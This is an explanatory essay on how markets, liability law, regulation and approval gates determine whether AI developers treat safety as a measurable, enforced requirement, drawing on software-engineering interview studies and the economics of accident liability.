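# Which deployment settings force AI developers to prioritize safety

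## What does it mean for a setting to force safety?

AI developers are the companies that train AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. How much work they put into making a model safe depends partly on their own judgement and partly on the deployment setting, which is the market, users, laws and contracts that surround an AI system in use, including use inside the company that built it. In some settings, a product cannot go on sale until someone outside the company accepts that it is safe. In others, the developer decides alone, and safety work competes with new features for engineers and time before a launch.

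Most leading developers now sell general-purpose models, which can do many tasks the developer did not choose. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research with advisers from more than 30 countries, found that most of what companies do to manage the risks of these models is voluntary, and that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed first.

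### Functions and qualities

Software engineers list the requirements for a planned system and usually sort them into two groups. Functional requirements specify what the system must do. Quality requirements, often called by the older name "non-functional requirements", specify how well it must do it, for example how safely, securely or fast. In an online shop, letting customers remove an item from the basket is a functional requirement, and reacting to every input within 10 milliseconds is a quality requirement.

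Both examples come from *Are "Non-functional" Requirements really Non-functional?* by Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández (2016), who doubted that functional and "non-functional" requirements differ as much as engineers assume. They classified 530 "non-functional" requirements from 11 industrial specifications and found that about 75% described the system's behavior, much as functional requirements do. Engineers could therefore specify and test many qualities in the same way as functions, so teams often can't justify leaving a quality vague by pointing to the nature of qualities.

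The wording of a requirement determines how people can check it. In *On Non-Functional Requirements*, Glinz words one requirement about customer data in three ways: the system shall prevent any unauthorized access to the data; the probability that an unauthorized person gets in shall be below 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000; and the database shall admit only users with an authorized name and password. An ordinary test can settle whether the system obeys the password rule, which counts as a functional requirement on the usual definitions even though its purpose is security. The probability has to be measured. The bare prohibition can't be verified directly, so people rely on their own judgement of the running system or on some substitute measure. Glinz adds that speed is the easy case because everyone already measures it in time and volume. For most other qualities, the people involved must first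 agree on what to measure.

### Safety properties of AI systems

A safety property is a quality of an AI system that lowers the chance or size of harm. The ISO/IEC international standard *Systems and software engineering* added safety to its list of software qualities only in its 2023 edition, which includes fail-safe behavior and hazard warnings as parts of safety. The table below lists the main safety properties of AI systems, with definitions that largely follow Bengio and colleagues. The last column shows how the owner of an online shop might measure each property in a customer-service agent, a language-model program that answers customers and can look up or change their orders.

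| Safety property | Meaning | A possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system consistently does its job under the conditions its makers designed it for | Share of refund answers that match the shop's policy |
| Robustness | It behaves safely in a wide range of circumstances, including deliberate attacks by users | Share of attacks that succeed |
| Security | It resists technical interference, such as cyberattacks or theft of the model | Hours of expert work an intruder needs |
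| Privacy | People keep control over who sees data about them | Leaks per 100,000 conversations |
| Refusal of dangerous requests | It declines to help with, say, building a weapon | Share of such requests that it answers |
| Alignment | It uses its abilities as people intend and stays within authorized tasks | Unauthorized actions per 1,000 tasks |
| Controllability | People can adjust or halt it | Seconds from a halt order to a full stop |

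All seven are quality requirements because they concern how the agent does the work the shop bought it for, and because they come in degrees. Refusal is the least obvious case, because "The agent shall refuse requests for weapon designs" reads like a functional requirement, much as Glinz's password rule does. But a language model that refuses a plain request may comply once the user rephrases it, so the useful requirement specifies how often the agent must refuse, and against how determined a user.

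### Five signs that a property is forced

A setting forces a safety property when pressure from outside the developer produces five signs that an observer could look for:

1. The property exists in writing, as a requirement for this particular product.
2. It has a measurable threshold, so that two people with the same test results would agree on whether the system passed.
3. It has a budget of staff, computing power and time.
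4. Failing it stops a release.
5. Someone outside the team that built the system checks it.

Lip service means calling safety important without showing these signs. This is an old pattern in software. *An Investigation into the Notion of Non-Functional Requirements* (Mairiza, Zowghi and Nurmuliani) reviewed 182 sources and found that engineers widely regard quality requirements as very important but often overlook them. Interview studies of software teams report the same.

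Many real cases lie somewhere in between. *AgentArcEval* (2025), a method for evaluating the design of AI agents, includes the case of Luna, an assistant for Australian tax professionals. From a catalogue of eleven qualities, researchers and the project's stakeholders picked seven for Luna, including accuracy, privacy and contestability, which means that users can challenge a recommendation. These qualities are in writing, but a requirement for "correct and precise" recommendations doesn't specify how many wrong ones are too many. The specifications that Eckhardt and colleagues collected also differ in precision between industries. One for railway equipment sets a minimum number of hours between wrong-side failures, which leave the railway in a dangerous state. One for managing buildings asks for "easy and efficient maintainability", and it is hard to see how a product could fail that requirement.

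Checking that a system meets a threshold also costs money. Suppose the shop's agent is allowed to leak customer data in fewer than one in 100,000 conversations. At a million conversations a month, that still permits almost ten leaks a month on average. To show with 95% confidence that the agent meets the limit, testers would need about 300,000 test conversations without a single leak, and the tests would have to resemble what real customers type. A company that sets this limit but pays for only 500 test conversations will learn little about whether the agent meets it.

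Where nobody demands such tests, developers may write few of them. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites a count of tests in open-source agent projects, which often have no paying customer or regulator to answer to. Only some 7–8% of the tests targeted quality requirements, mostly security. Part of the reason is technical, because testers need hostile inputs, realistic workloads and a way to make connected tools fail on purpose, which current agent frameworks rarely offer. The percentage is only a rough guide to effort, since one good security test can take longer to build than fifty simple ones.

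The power to stop a release and the outside check are strongest together. Under an approval gate, nobody may sell or use a product until someone outside the developer approves it. Approval often rests on certification, which is an authorized body's formal finding that a product or process meets a written standard, or on a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An outside check can also exist without a gate. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's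 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight. If so, a release may go ahead even if an auditor finds a fault.

### Who bears the loss

Four parties matter when an AI system does harm. The developer trains the model. The deployer is the company or public body that puts the model into a product or service. The user is the person who types or talks to it. A third party is anyone else it affects. One company can be both developer and deployer, for instance when it runs its own model for its staff.

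The EU's AI Act divides the roles a little differently. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which lists the Act's definitions, describes a "provider" as anyone who develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. That includes the developer, but also a firm that builds a product on somebody else's model. A "deployer" is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for private purposes.

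Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent where her parcel is, and the agent answers with a stranger's name, home address and order. The stranger may lose most, if the customer is a fraudster or someone he moved house to avoid. The customer may also be harmed if she acts on the wrong delivery date, or if the shop locks her account while it investigates. The shop, as deployer, may have to pay a fine, send letters of apology and lose some customers. The developer may lose the shop's business, or owe the shop compensation if their contract provides for it.

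Law and contracts determine how much of the loss falls on the seller, the buyer and the stranger who was harmed. The stranger's share is an externality, a cost borne by someone outside the sale. ISO/IEC count the public among a product's stakeholders, but that gives the stranger no say over the release. A court can shift his loss back to the companies. Under strict liability, they would have to pay for harm they caused whether or not anyone was careless; under ordinary negligence rules, he would have to show carelessness. Neither rule helps him much against a judgment-proof company, one too poor to pay the damages a court could award, and such a company also has less reason to fear a lawsuit. Whoever expects to pay for harm has a motive to demand safety, and economic explanations of why markets differ start from that motive.

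### One model in four settings

The same language model could go into four products. Its weights, the numbers that training produced, are identical in each.

A developer's own management can block the release of a consumer chatbot. It is unclear whether the US government can. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models before release under voluntary agreements with five developers (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). In August the White House finalized a broader testing framework, also voluntary, but it had not published it by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system and says outsiders don't know, among other things, what range of models it covers.

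A bank can refuse to switch on an AI customer-service agent. Banking supervisors can object, but they do not ordinarily approve each such tool before launch.

If the model is a diagnostic medical device that analyses scans or symptoms, a regulator or its delegate can normally keep it off the market. This body is the Food and Drug Administration in the United States and usually a notified body in the EU, which is an independent organisation with official authority to assess products.

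If the model performs an aircraft function, such as choosing the right checklist when a warning light comes on, the Federal Aviation Administration can block it in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency can block it in the EU. The aircraft's manufacturer can also decline to install the model.

The qualities people ask for vary in a similar way. When Mairiza and colleagues sorted the literature by industry, safety was among the relevant qualities for energy, medicine and transport. For banking, the list included accuracy, confidentiality and security, but not safety. Because the list is based on what people wrote about, it can't show who had the power to insist on these qualities.

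### Conviction and pressure

A developer may also put safety first because its leaders and staff believe in it, and from outside this can look the same as being forced to. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. Most such measures were voluntary at the time, which suggests conviction, but fear of scandal or future laws would have led to the same decision. OpenAI's decision in June 2026 to let the US government review its models before release is even harder to interpret. The executive order behind it was voluntary, as Dent noted in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (2026), but a month earlier Axios had mentioned reports that the administration was considering "pre-clearance" of new models, which sounds compulsory.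 One way to distinguish conviction from outside pressure is to ask who could remove a safeguard. If the developer's management can lower the threshold or waive the test on its own authority, the safeguard depends on conviction and lasts only as long as management holds it. Another way is to compare one developer's products across settings, since a safeguard that appears only where a customer or regulator insists on it probably owes little to belief.

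## What do software teams do with quality requirements?

Most of the evidence on this question comes from interviews and surveys in which practitioners describe their own projects. Researchers unanimously agree that quality requirements matter, as Glinz observed, but they don't agree on how teams should gather, record or check them. The interviews show whether teams write quality requirements down, put numbers on them, pay for them and test the results.

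### Writing requirements down and checking them

For *Non-Functional Requirements in Software Architecture Practice* (2012), Ameller, Ayala and colleagues interviewed 13 software architects at 12 organisations in Spain. Software architects make the main design and technology decisions for a system. Each interview lasted about an hour and covered one project that the architect had picked, such as a web shop for motorcycle parts or a logistics system for a fast-food chain.

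Nine of the 13 architects had written down no quality requirements. Of the other four, two recorded only their first ideas and then stopped keeping track. Only two architects put numbers on any of their quality requirements. One of those who kept no record said that documentation costs money, and some thought it necessary only if the client demanded it or the software was for a critical field.

Eleven architects nevertheless said their project had met all its quality requirements. Asked how they knew, most gave vague answers. Eight architects had checked the finished system against some of the requirements, but each had covered only one to three types, from among efficiency, accuracy, usability and reliability. None of the architects mentioned checking security, although two had said they took it for granted in any system. One architect checked nothing and waited for the client to complain.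 Four gave no details, so more than eight may have checked some requirements.

Clients rarely helped set quality requirements. In ten of the projects, the architect alone decided on them. One client never mentioned how fast web pages should load, then complained when they took more than two seconds. Quality requirements are easy to abandon when the people who set them also have to meet them, because those people can lower them without anyone outside noticing.

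One project, a system for managing aerospace launch bases, was very different. The client, an aerospace department, supplied its own well-defined quality requirements, and the team wrote them in special templates to make each one clear and verifiable. The team used risk models and failure trees (diagrams that trace an accident back to the faults that could cause it), and checked reliability with statistical analysis and simulation. The project's architect was the only one of the 13 to mention the safety of people. Better training in the theory probably doesn't explain the difference, since this architect defined maintainability incorrectly.

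This rigor took more than a client who led on quality requirements. Clients also led on them in two other projects, for a software company and a bank, but neither architect documented any. The aerospace client may have been better at specifying what it wanted, or the danger of the work may have made everyone careful. The project had also run for 15 years, longer than any other in the sample, which gave the team more time to benefit from the work of creating its templates. One respondent is not enough evidence to separate these explanations. In a smaller example of outside pressure, public regulations required the team on a university project to make its system accessible to people with disabilities.

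The Spanish results resemble those of an older study. Borg and colleagues (2003), as summarized by Ameller and colleagues, interviewed 14 people at two Swedish companies, one in telecommunications and one in meteorology. Both companies knew that quality requirements were important but concentrated on functional requirements. They worded many quality requirements so vaguely that testing them was slow or impossible.

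*ImReq* (2026), which presents a tool that uses a language model to improve the wording of requirements, surveyed ten practitioners, mainly from small and medium-sized companies in Thailand. All ten had trouble with ambiguous requirements. None used a formal checklist, standard or tool to review them, though half spent more than five hours per project on such reviews. The questions covered requirements of every kind, so the answers don't show whether quality requirements fared worse than functional ones.

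### What teams drop before release

A team can write down a requirement and still drop it before the product ships. For *Quality Requirements in Industrial Practice*, Berntsson Svensson, Gorschek and colleagues interviewed 22 people, a product manager and a project leader from the same project at each of 11 companies in Sweden. All 11 companies made embedded systems, in which software runs inside a device such as a phone or an industrial robot. Six sold mainly to other businesses and five to consumers.

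Each interviewee ranked the five most important qualities of their product. The first received five points, the second four, and so on down to one. The table shows the top three for each group.

| Rank | Companies selling to businesses | Companies selling to consumers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety (25 points) | Usability (39 points) |
| 2 | Performance (24) | Performance (21) |
| 3 | Reliability (22) | Stability (11) |

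With 12 interviewees in the business group and ten in the consumer group, the highest possible scores were 60 and 50. Safety came first in the business group with less than half the possible points, one point ahead of performance. The difference between the groups in how they ranked safety had a p-value of 0.01, which means a gap at least this large would appear about one time in 100 if the groups valued safety equally. But interviewees could choose from 23 qualities, and if the researchers compared the groups on all of them, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong in about one study out of five.

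The danger of the products could also explain the ranking, even if the customers had no influence. Three of the six business sellers, but none of the consumer sellers, made control systems, which run machinery and can injure workers no matter who buys them. However, several interviewees said that safety mattered because they sold to industry and not to consumers.

On average, teams dropped 19% of the quality requirements they had planned. The interviewees gave three main reasons: poor cost estimates, a lack of resources, and the lower priority of quality requirements compared with functional ones. Costs are hard to estimate because a quality requirement, such as one for speed, affects almost every function of a system, and a team may discover the true cost only when the deadline is close. One project leader said that removing quality requirements let the team deliver on time. Another interviewee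 said that the company drops requirements it doesn't understand, and that the quality requirements most important to the customer are usually the hardest to understand.

Business sellers reported dropping an average of 41% of quality requirements in the worst case, against 31% for consumer sellers. If business customers forced their suppliers to take quality seriously, the business sellers should have dropped less. But the averages rest on only 11 answers from business sellers and seven from consumer sellers, and a few extreme answers pull them upward. One manager at a business seller thought a project could lose all its quality requirements. At one consumer company, the manager put the worst case at 90% and the project leader put it at 5%. The median answer was 20% in both groups. The figures therefore don't establish that business sellers drop more, but they give no sign that they drop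 less. Larger projects may also partly explain the difference, because the business sellers' worst cost estimates were off by 115% on average, about twice as much as the consumer sellers' estimates.

The business sellers were especially ready to drop qualities that customers cannot see, such as maintainability and testability. Safety is only partly visible to buyers. The buyer of an industrial robot can press the emergency stop and watch the arm halt, but can't see how the software would handle a sensor fault that occurs once in ten years. A team that keeps what the customer notices would keep the emergency stop but might put less work into handling the fault. Dropping testability also makes it harder for anyone else to find out how the software handles the fault.

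Asking two people about each project showed that self-reports can be unreliable. At seven of the 11 companies, the manager and the project leader disagreed about how often the team put numbers on its quality requirements. At one, the manager answered "never" and the project leader "always". When asked what happens after a team drops a requirement, the managers at most of the companies said that someone analyses the consequences, though often only if customers are directly affected, while the project leaders said that nobody does. Ameller and colleagues had only one respondent for each project, so they could not have detected disagreements like these.

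### Differences between industries

The aerospace architect suggests that the industry matters more than the type of customer. The literature review by Mairiza and colleagues also suggests this, since it lists safety for only three of eight fields of use. But the review is weak evidence because its list for government and military software omits safety, which can hardly reflect how engineers build software for weapons.

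Better evidence comes from *Views on Quality Requirements in Academia and Practice* (Vogelsang, Eckhardt and colleagues, 2020). In February 2016, the researchers asked practitioners how much they agreed with 21 claims from research papers, such as the claim that quality requirements are sometimes ignored. Of the 109 people who completed the survey, 103 met the conditions for the analysis. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how the odds of agreeing changed with a respondent's industry, role, company size and other circumstances.

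Most respondents agreed that teams sometimes ignore quality requirements and often give them too little priority. Respondents from the railway industry were much less likely than others to agree that teams concentrate on functional requirements at the start, overlook many quality requirements, leave them undocumented, or validate only a few types at the end. Respondents from avionics (aircraft electronics) also tended to reject the claim that many quality requirements remain undiscovered, and were unusually likely to call testing them time-consuming. The odds of agreeing that teams sometimes ignore quality requirements were about 53 times higher for people who made consumer software than for a middling group, and about 14 times lower for those who made embedded systems.

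Railways and aviation need outside approval for much of what they build, so these answers fit the idea that outside pressure works. Answers from healthcare and the car industry, which also face safety rules, fit it less well. Respondents from both were more likely than others to agree that teams validate only a few types of quality requirement, and healthcare respondents also tended to agree that many quality requirements remain undiscovered. "Healthcare" may include hospital booking systems as well as medical devices, and people in strict industries may judge their own work harshly. Rules for one quality, such as safety, may also leave teams free to neglect the rest.

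The size of the estimated effects is a reason for caution. For railway respondents, the odds of agreeing that teams validate only a few types of quality requirements were lower by a factor of more than 260, which usually means that a handful of people gave similar answers. Vogelsang and colleagues say that few respondents came from railways or consumer software and that those few may not represent their fields. The consumer-software respondents were also unusually likely to deny that teams validate only a few types, which is hard to reconcile with their view that teams ignore some requirements altogether. People on small projects were less likely to report that teams ignore quality requirements, so some of the apparent differences between industries could come from project size.

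### Teams that build with machine learning

In machine learning, a system learns its behavior from data instead of following rules that programmers wrote. For *Non-functional Requirements for Machine Learning*, Habibullah and Horkoff (2021) interviewed ten engineers and researchers with industrial experience in the field, six of them in Sweden, in the winter of 2020–21. All ten said that quality requirements were important to a product's success, but they had few settled ways of handling them. Eight thought of quality requirements as applying to the trained model, four to the whole software and two to the data, and some gave more than one answer. An interviewee in digital healthcare said that the team's handling of quality requirements was far behind its handling of functional requirements. Clients often did not know about quality requirements and so had no expectations about them, much like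 the Spanish clients a decade earlier.

One of the ten was a functional safety expert in the car industry, whose job was to prevent malfunctions from becoming dangerous. This expert's team used a tool that linked each safety requirement to a test. For machine learning, however, the expert was "not aware of any possible measure yet", and the team tested the system and judged from the results whether it was safe. The expert had worked in industry for only three years, so a more experienced colleague might have known of a measure. Still, the case shows that a team can have a strict safety procedure but lack the number it is supposed to check.

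Later literature reviews have listed more qualities without solving this problem. *Classification and Challenges of Non-Functional Requirements in ML-Enabled Systems* (De Martino and Palomba, 2023) reviews 69 papers and identifies 30 quality requirements and more than 23 challenges in meeting them. *Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning* (Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff, 2022) compiles definitions of such requirements. It defines accuracy as the number of correct predictions out of all predictions, which a tester can calculate. It defines safety as the absence of failures or conditions that make a system dangerous, but a tester must decide which conditions count before calculating it.

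Since then, many teams have stopped training their own models and now build products on large language models. Between February and May 2025, Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who worked on such products for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), at organisations from startups to some of the largest American companies. Twelve began with "vibe checks", the practitioners' term for trying the system out and forming an impression. Seventeen collected feedback from users and 15 consulted experts, such as lawyers who checked legal answers. Nobody ran a full set of standard benchmarks, the public tests used to compare models, because they could learn little about a particular product from the scores. Eleven were trying to turn their habits into a repeatable method, but most had not yet succeeded.

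High stakes didn't guarantee a formal method. An engineer on a system that transcribes clinical conversations said that one wrong word could negate an entire report, but that the team had not yet formalized its evaluation. A data scientist who built tools for police began with a gut feeling about the answers, then moved on to a structured comparison that users rated. The approach closest to safety engineering came from a data scientist in marketing, who listed the outcomes to prevent, derived requirements from them and matched every test to a requirement, apparently out of personal enthusiasm for the method. Such conviction can evidently produce rigor without regulation, but it is harder to rely on, and ten of the 19 interviewees described having to argue for evaluation inside their own organisations.

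Teams at Microsoft, a larger company, had similar trouble. Nahar and colleagues studied them through 26 interviews and 332 survey responses and found, according to van der Maden and colleagues, that 76.6% of testing effort was manual and only 36.3% of teams had proper ways to evaluate their products. Money and expertise alone were not enough to solve the problem. Both studies describe an early stage of a fast-moving technology, and some of these teams have probably improved their methods since. Still, the broad pattern is familiar from ordinary software, where people call quality important but many can't say what level would be enough.

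### Why safety is hard to state as a threshold

Setting a threshold requires agreeing on which event to count and in which situations to count it. Both are hard to settle for a learned system.

The situations are the bigger problem for a general-purpose model. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, point out that companies often design such systems to be open-ended, so there is no fixed list of uses to test. Even for a single use, the failure rate depends on who the users are. Suppose the online shop's customer-service agent leaks personal data in one of every million conversations with ordinary customers, and in one of every 100 with people who are trying to extract it. If *a* is the share of conversations that come from such attackers, then:

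overall leak rate = (1 − *a*) × 0.000001 + *a* × 0.01

With one attacker in 10,000 conversations, the agent leaks data about twice per million conversations, well under a limit of ten per million. With one in 100, the same model leaks about 101 times per million, about ten times the limit. A developer can't promise the shop a leak rate without knowing how many attackers the shop will attract, and neither can know that before launch.

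Testing is also difficult because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. A single good answer proves little, so a tester has to repeat each question many times. The results also soon go out of date. Most of the 19 practitioners used models that another company trains and replaces, and each new model can change a product's failure rate even when the product's own code stays the same.

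People may also disagree about what counts as a failure. A leaked address clearly does, but a misleading answer is harder to judge. Weidinger and colleagues say that measuring misinformation would require finding out whether a statement is false, whether people are likely to believe it, and how it spreads. Testing the model's answers can settle only the first. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025) reports interviews with 12 people whose job was to evaluate systems based on language models. They were asked about public tests for representational harms, such as demeaning portrayals of a social group, and described obstacles that limited their use of these tests. Among other qualities, the researchers looked for tests that a team could adapt to a different system and setting.

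Teams can also struggle to act on a bad test score. In ordinary software, a failed test often leads to a faulty line of code. In a product built on a language model, the failure may come from the code, the model, the written instructions to the model, or the search step that fetches documents for it. For this reason, several teams gathered plenty of test results but could not turn them into improvements, a problem van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap. It weakens the case for paying for tests, because a manager may reasonably ask what the team would do with the results.

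A company can reduce some of these difficulties by narrowing how its system is used. Car makers define an operational design domain, the conditions in which an automated function is meant to work, such as motorways in dry weather. Testers can then sample only those conditions. A deployer can similarly restrict a language model, for example by letting the shop's agent discuss only orders and refunds. The developer of a general-purpose model has less room to narrow its use, because it sells the model for its breadth.

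Difficulty of measurement also only partly explains why teams neglect qualities. Performance is easy to specify and test, yet the Swedish companies that sold to consumers dropped it more often than other qualities. Security tests existed in 2012, but none of the Spanish architects mentioned running one. Measures can also emerge once people need them, as they have in other industries. Weidinger and colleagues describe how efforts to make cars safer first focused on drivers' mistakes and later on "crashworthiness", a car's ability to protect people in a crash. In Europe that concept has since grown to cover pedestrians and cyclists. Campaigners and regulators pressed for safer cars before a finished measure of car safety existed, and kept pressing during the decades engineers took to develop one.

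### Does outside pressure explain the difference?

These studies are weak evidence that outside pressure makes teams take safety seriously. The aerospace architect and the railway respondents support that conclusion, but there may have been only a handful of them in all, and they had a reason to present their work favorably. Documentation is compulsory in their industries, so admitting that a team skips it means admitting a breach, a risk that makers of consumer software don't face.

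A product's danger could also explain both why it is regulated and why its engineers are careful. Governments regulate trains because trains can kill, and engineers who know this may test thoroughly regardless of what the law requires. To separate the effect of regulation from the effect of danger, researchers would need to compare equally dangerous products that do and don't need approval, or look at how certified companies work in practice. None of these interview studies made that comparison.

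The samples are narrow in other ways. The studies of ordinary software took place mainly in Spain and Sweden, and researchers based in Germany and Sweden distributed the 2016 survey partly through their personal contacts. Courts, insurers and customers elsewhere may put more or less pressure on software teams. The interviews about language models were mostly with people who build on somebody else's model, so they can show how a product team tests a chatbot, but not how the developer of the underlying model decides whether to release it.

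Selling to businesses is also a poor substitute for being regulated. A business customer may ask for more safety than a consumer would, but it can also waive a requirement. One Swedish product manager said that when the company can't deliver a quality it has promised, it first asks the customer whether that is acceptable. A factory owner might agree, perhaps in return for earlier delivery, even though the risk may fall on the workers next to the machine. If the product had to pass an approval gate, someone who gains nothing from the early delivery would also have to consent.

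## Why is a quality mandatory in one market and optional in another?

Economists explain such differences between markets by asking when a company profits from taking care. This depends on six conditions: whether the victim is the buyer, whether the buyer can see the quality before paying, whether victims can trace harm to the product's maker, whether the maker can pay for that harm, whether anyone can test the quality, and whether someone can block the sale.

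Most of this theory treats companies as if they cared only about profit. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) makes the same assumption about AI companies, but only as a worst case, since the other motives of the people who run and staff these companies mostly favor safety.

### Who gets hurt and what the buyer can see

If customers are the only possible victims and they know the risks, the market can make a product safe without help from the law. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) explains that such customers pay less for a risky product, so the seller loses money by making it risky. For example, a ladder with a visibly cracked rung sells cheaply or not at all.

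Strangers lack the influence that customers have, because they aren't paying. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the cars. Drivers and pedestrians both want brakes that work, but with some AI systems, the buyer and the stranger want different things. Bengio and colleagues describe someone using an image generator to make sexual pictures of a real person without her consent. The user gets what he asked for and she is harmed, so more demanding customers would not solve the problem.

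Even buyers who are at risk themselves can't reward a quality they can't see. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses the used-car market to show how much damage this can do. Suppose that owners' valuations of their cars are spread evenly from $0 to $2,000, and that buyers would value each car at 50% more than its owner does. Every car should then be sold. But only the owners know which cars are good. At a price of $1,000, the owners of the better cars keep them, and the cars on offer are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody will pay $1,000. If the price falls to $750, more of the good cars leave the market, and the average car on offer is worth only about $560 to a buyer. At every price, the average car on offer is worth less to buyers than the price, so no cars are sold.

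Someone choosing a chatbot can judge its writing in an afternoon, but can't find out how often it will leak private data. Published test results don't help much. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that reporting on responsible AI tests was sparse compared with reporting on capability tests, according to *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards* (Wray, 2026).

The market for AI has not collapsed like Akerlof's market for used cars. One possible reason is that AI developers often don't know how safe their own models are. In Akerlof's model, trade continues when buyers and sellers are equally ignorant. But buyers still pay the same price for a safe product as for a dangerous one, so the more careful developer earns nothing extra.

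### Tracing the harm and paying for it

Courts can make a company pay for harm to strangers. In Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a company chooses how much to spend on care, *x*, so as to minimize its total expected cost:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min{*h*, *y*}

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident, which falls as the company spends more, and *q* is the chance that the victim sues. The last term is the smaller of the harm, *h*, and the company's assets, *y*, because a court can't collect more than the company has. Unless every victim sues and the company can pay in full, it spends too little on care. Its spending also stops rising once the possible harm exceeds its assets, so a company worth $80 million would spend no more to prevent an $8 billion accident than an $80 million one.

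The chance of a lawsuit depends largely on whether the victim can tell who caused the harm. If a man cuts down a tree and it lands on his neighbor's garage, the neighbor knows who is responsible. If a worker develops lung cancer, the cause could be his workplace, medical X-rays or neither. Sometimes the harm is also spread across many victims, each of whom loses too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile. With AI, Bengio and colleagues note, it can be hard to trace harm to a particular design choice, and responsibility is divided among the model's developer, the companies that build on it, and the users. The stranger whose address leaked from the online shop's customer-service agent may never learn how the fraudster got it.

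In principle, courts could make up for the cases they miss by raising damages in the others. If only 40% of victims can trace their harm to the company responsible, a company that pays two and a half times the harm in those cases pays, on average, for all the harm it causes. But this works only if the company can afford the larger sum, so it is least useful for the largest accidents.

The AI accidents that worry people most could cost more than any company owns. Askell and colleagues expect companies to give too little weight to these risks if their losses are capped at what they can pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the struggle to survive makes this worse for startups, even those with high valuations. A company that may run out of money next year has little reason to spend on preventing a disaster that might be ten years away.

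### Testing the quality and refusing the sale

A regulator can act before anyone gets hurt. In Shavell's model, a company has to meet a standard of care before it may operate, so its wealth and its chance of being sued no longer matter. But the regulator knows less than the company about the particular risk, so in the model it sets one standard for every company, which is too strict for the least dangerous and too lax for the most dangerous.

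Shavell illustrates the trade-off with invented companies that could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. If regulation is the only protection, the best standard requires each company to spend $86.12 on care. The table shows how the best standard changes when victims can also sue.

| Company's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better policy if used alone | Best required spending if victims can also sue |
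|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the first two cases, it works best for the regulator to set a low minimum and for the fear of lawsuits to push the more dangerous companies beyond it. In the third case, that fear is too weak to make any company exceed the minimum, so safety depends entirely on the regulator.

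Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, adds administrative costs to the comparison and argues that societies have broadly chosen sensibly between liability and regulation, leaving harm from falling trees to the courts and regulating many hazards to health and the environment. The earlier paper presents this match between theory and practice only tentatively, because interest groups also influence what governments regulate.

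A regulator needs a way to tell whether a product meets the standard. For pasteurized milk, a thermometer and a clock are enough for much of the check. Bengio and colleagues note that computer scientists can't yet give firm numerical assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behavior. Mature safety-critical industries often require such numbers. Askell and colleagues point out that regulators who can't measure the risk may be too strict or too lenient.

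Courts have a similar problem under negligence rules, since a judge must decide how much care would have been enough. Under strict liability, the court needs to establish only the harm and who caused it, which is an advantage when a quality is hard to test. Uncertainty about what courts will decide can also discourage companies from doing useful things. For that reason, *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) argues that it can be better to set safety standards in advance and reduce or remove liability for companies that meet them.

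A test has much more force if someone can block the sale of a product that fails it. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies don't cut safety to beat each other to market, although speed is valuable to them too. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces have together raised minimum safety standards to an acceptable level. They don't try to separate these influences, so we can't tell from this example how much the power to keep a drug off the market contributes.

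### A worked example

A simple inequality shows how the conditions work together. Suppose a developer is considering a safeguard that checks an AI agent's actions before they take effect. If it cares only about profit, it will add the safeguard when

*s* × *q* × Δ*p* × *H* + *V* > *C* + *D*

The left side is what the developer gains, and the right side is what it pays. All the figures below are invented for illustration.

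| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | Share of the loss the developer must pay if victims trace the harm to it | 0.5 |
| *q* | Chance that they do trace it | 0.4 |
| Δ*p* | Cut in the probability of an accident | 1 percentage point |
| *H* | Harm if the accident happens | $500 million |
| *V* | Profit from sales gained because of the safeguard | $0 |
| *C* | Cost of the safeguard | $1 million |
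| *D* | Revenue lost to the delay | $1.5 million |

The safeguard prevents an average of $5 million in harm (1% of $500 million) and costs the developer $2.5 million in lost revenue, so it should be worthwhile for society. The lost revenue is only a rough measure of the delay's cost to everyone, since some of it may go to a rival. But the developer saves only $1 million in expected damages (0.5 × 0.4 × $5 million). Adding the safeguard would leave it $1.5 million worse off, so it declines.

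Fixing only one part of the legal system wouldn't be enough here. If the developer had to pay for the whole loss but victims could still trace only 40% of accidents, safety would save it $2 million, which is still less than safety costs. If victims could trace every accident but the developer still paid only half the loss, safety would save it $2.5 million, just enough to break even.

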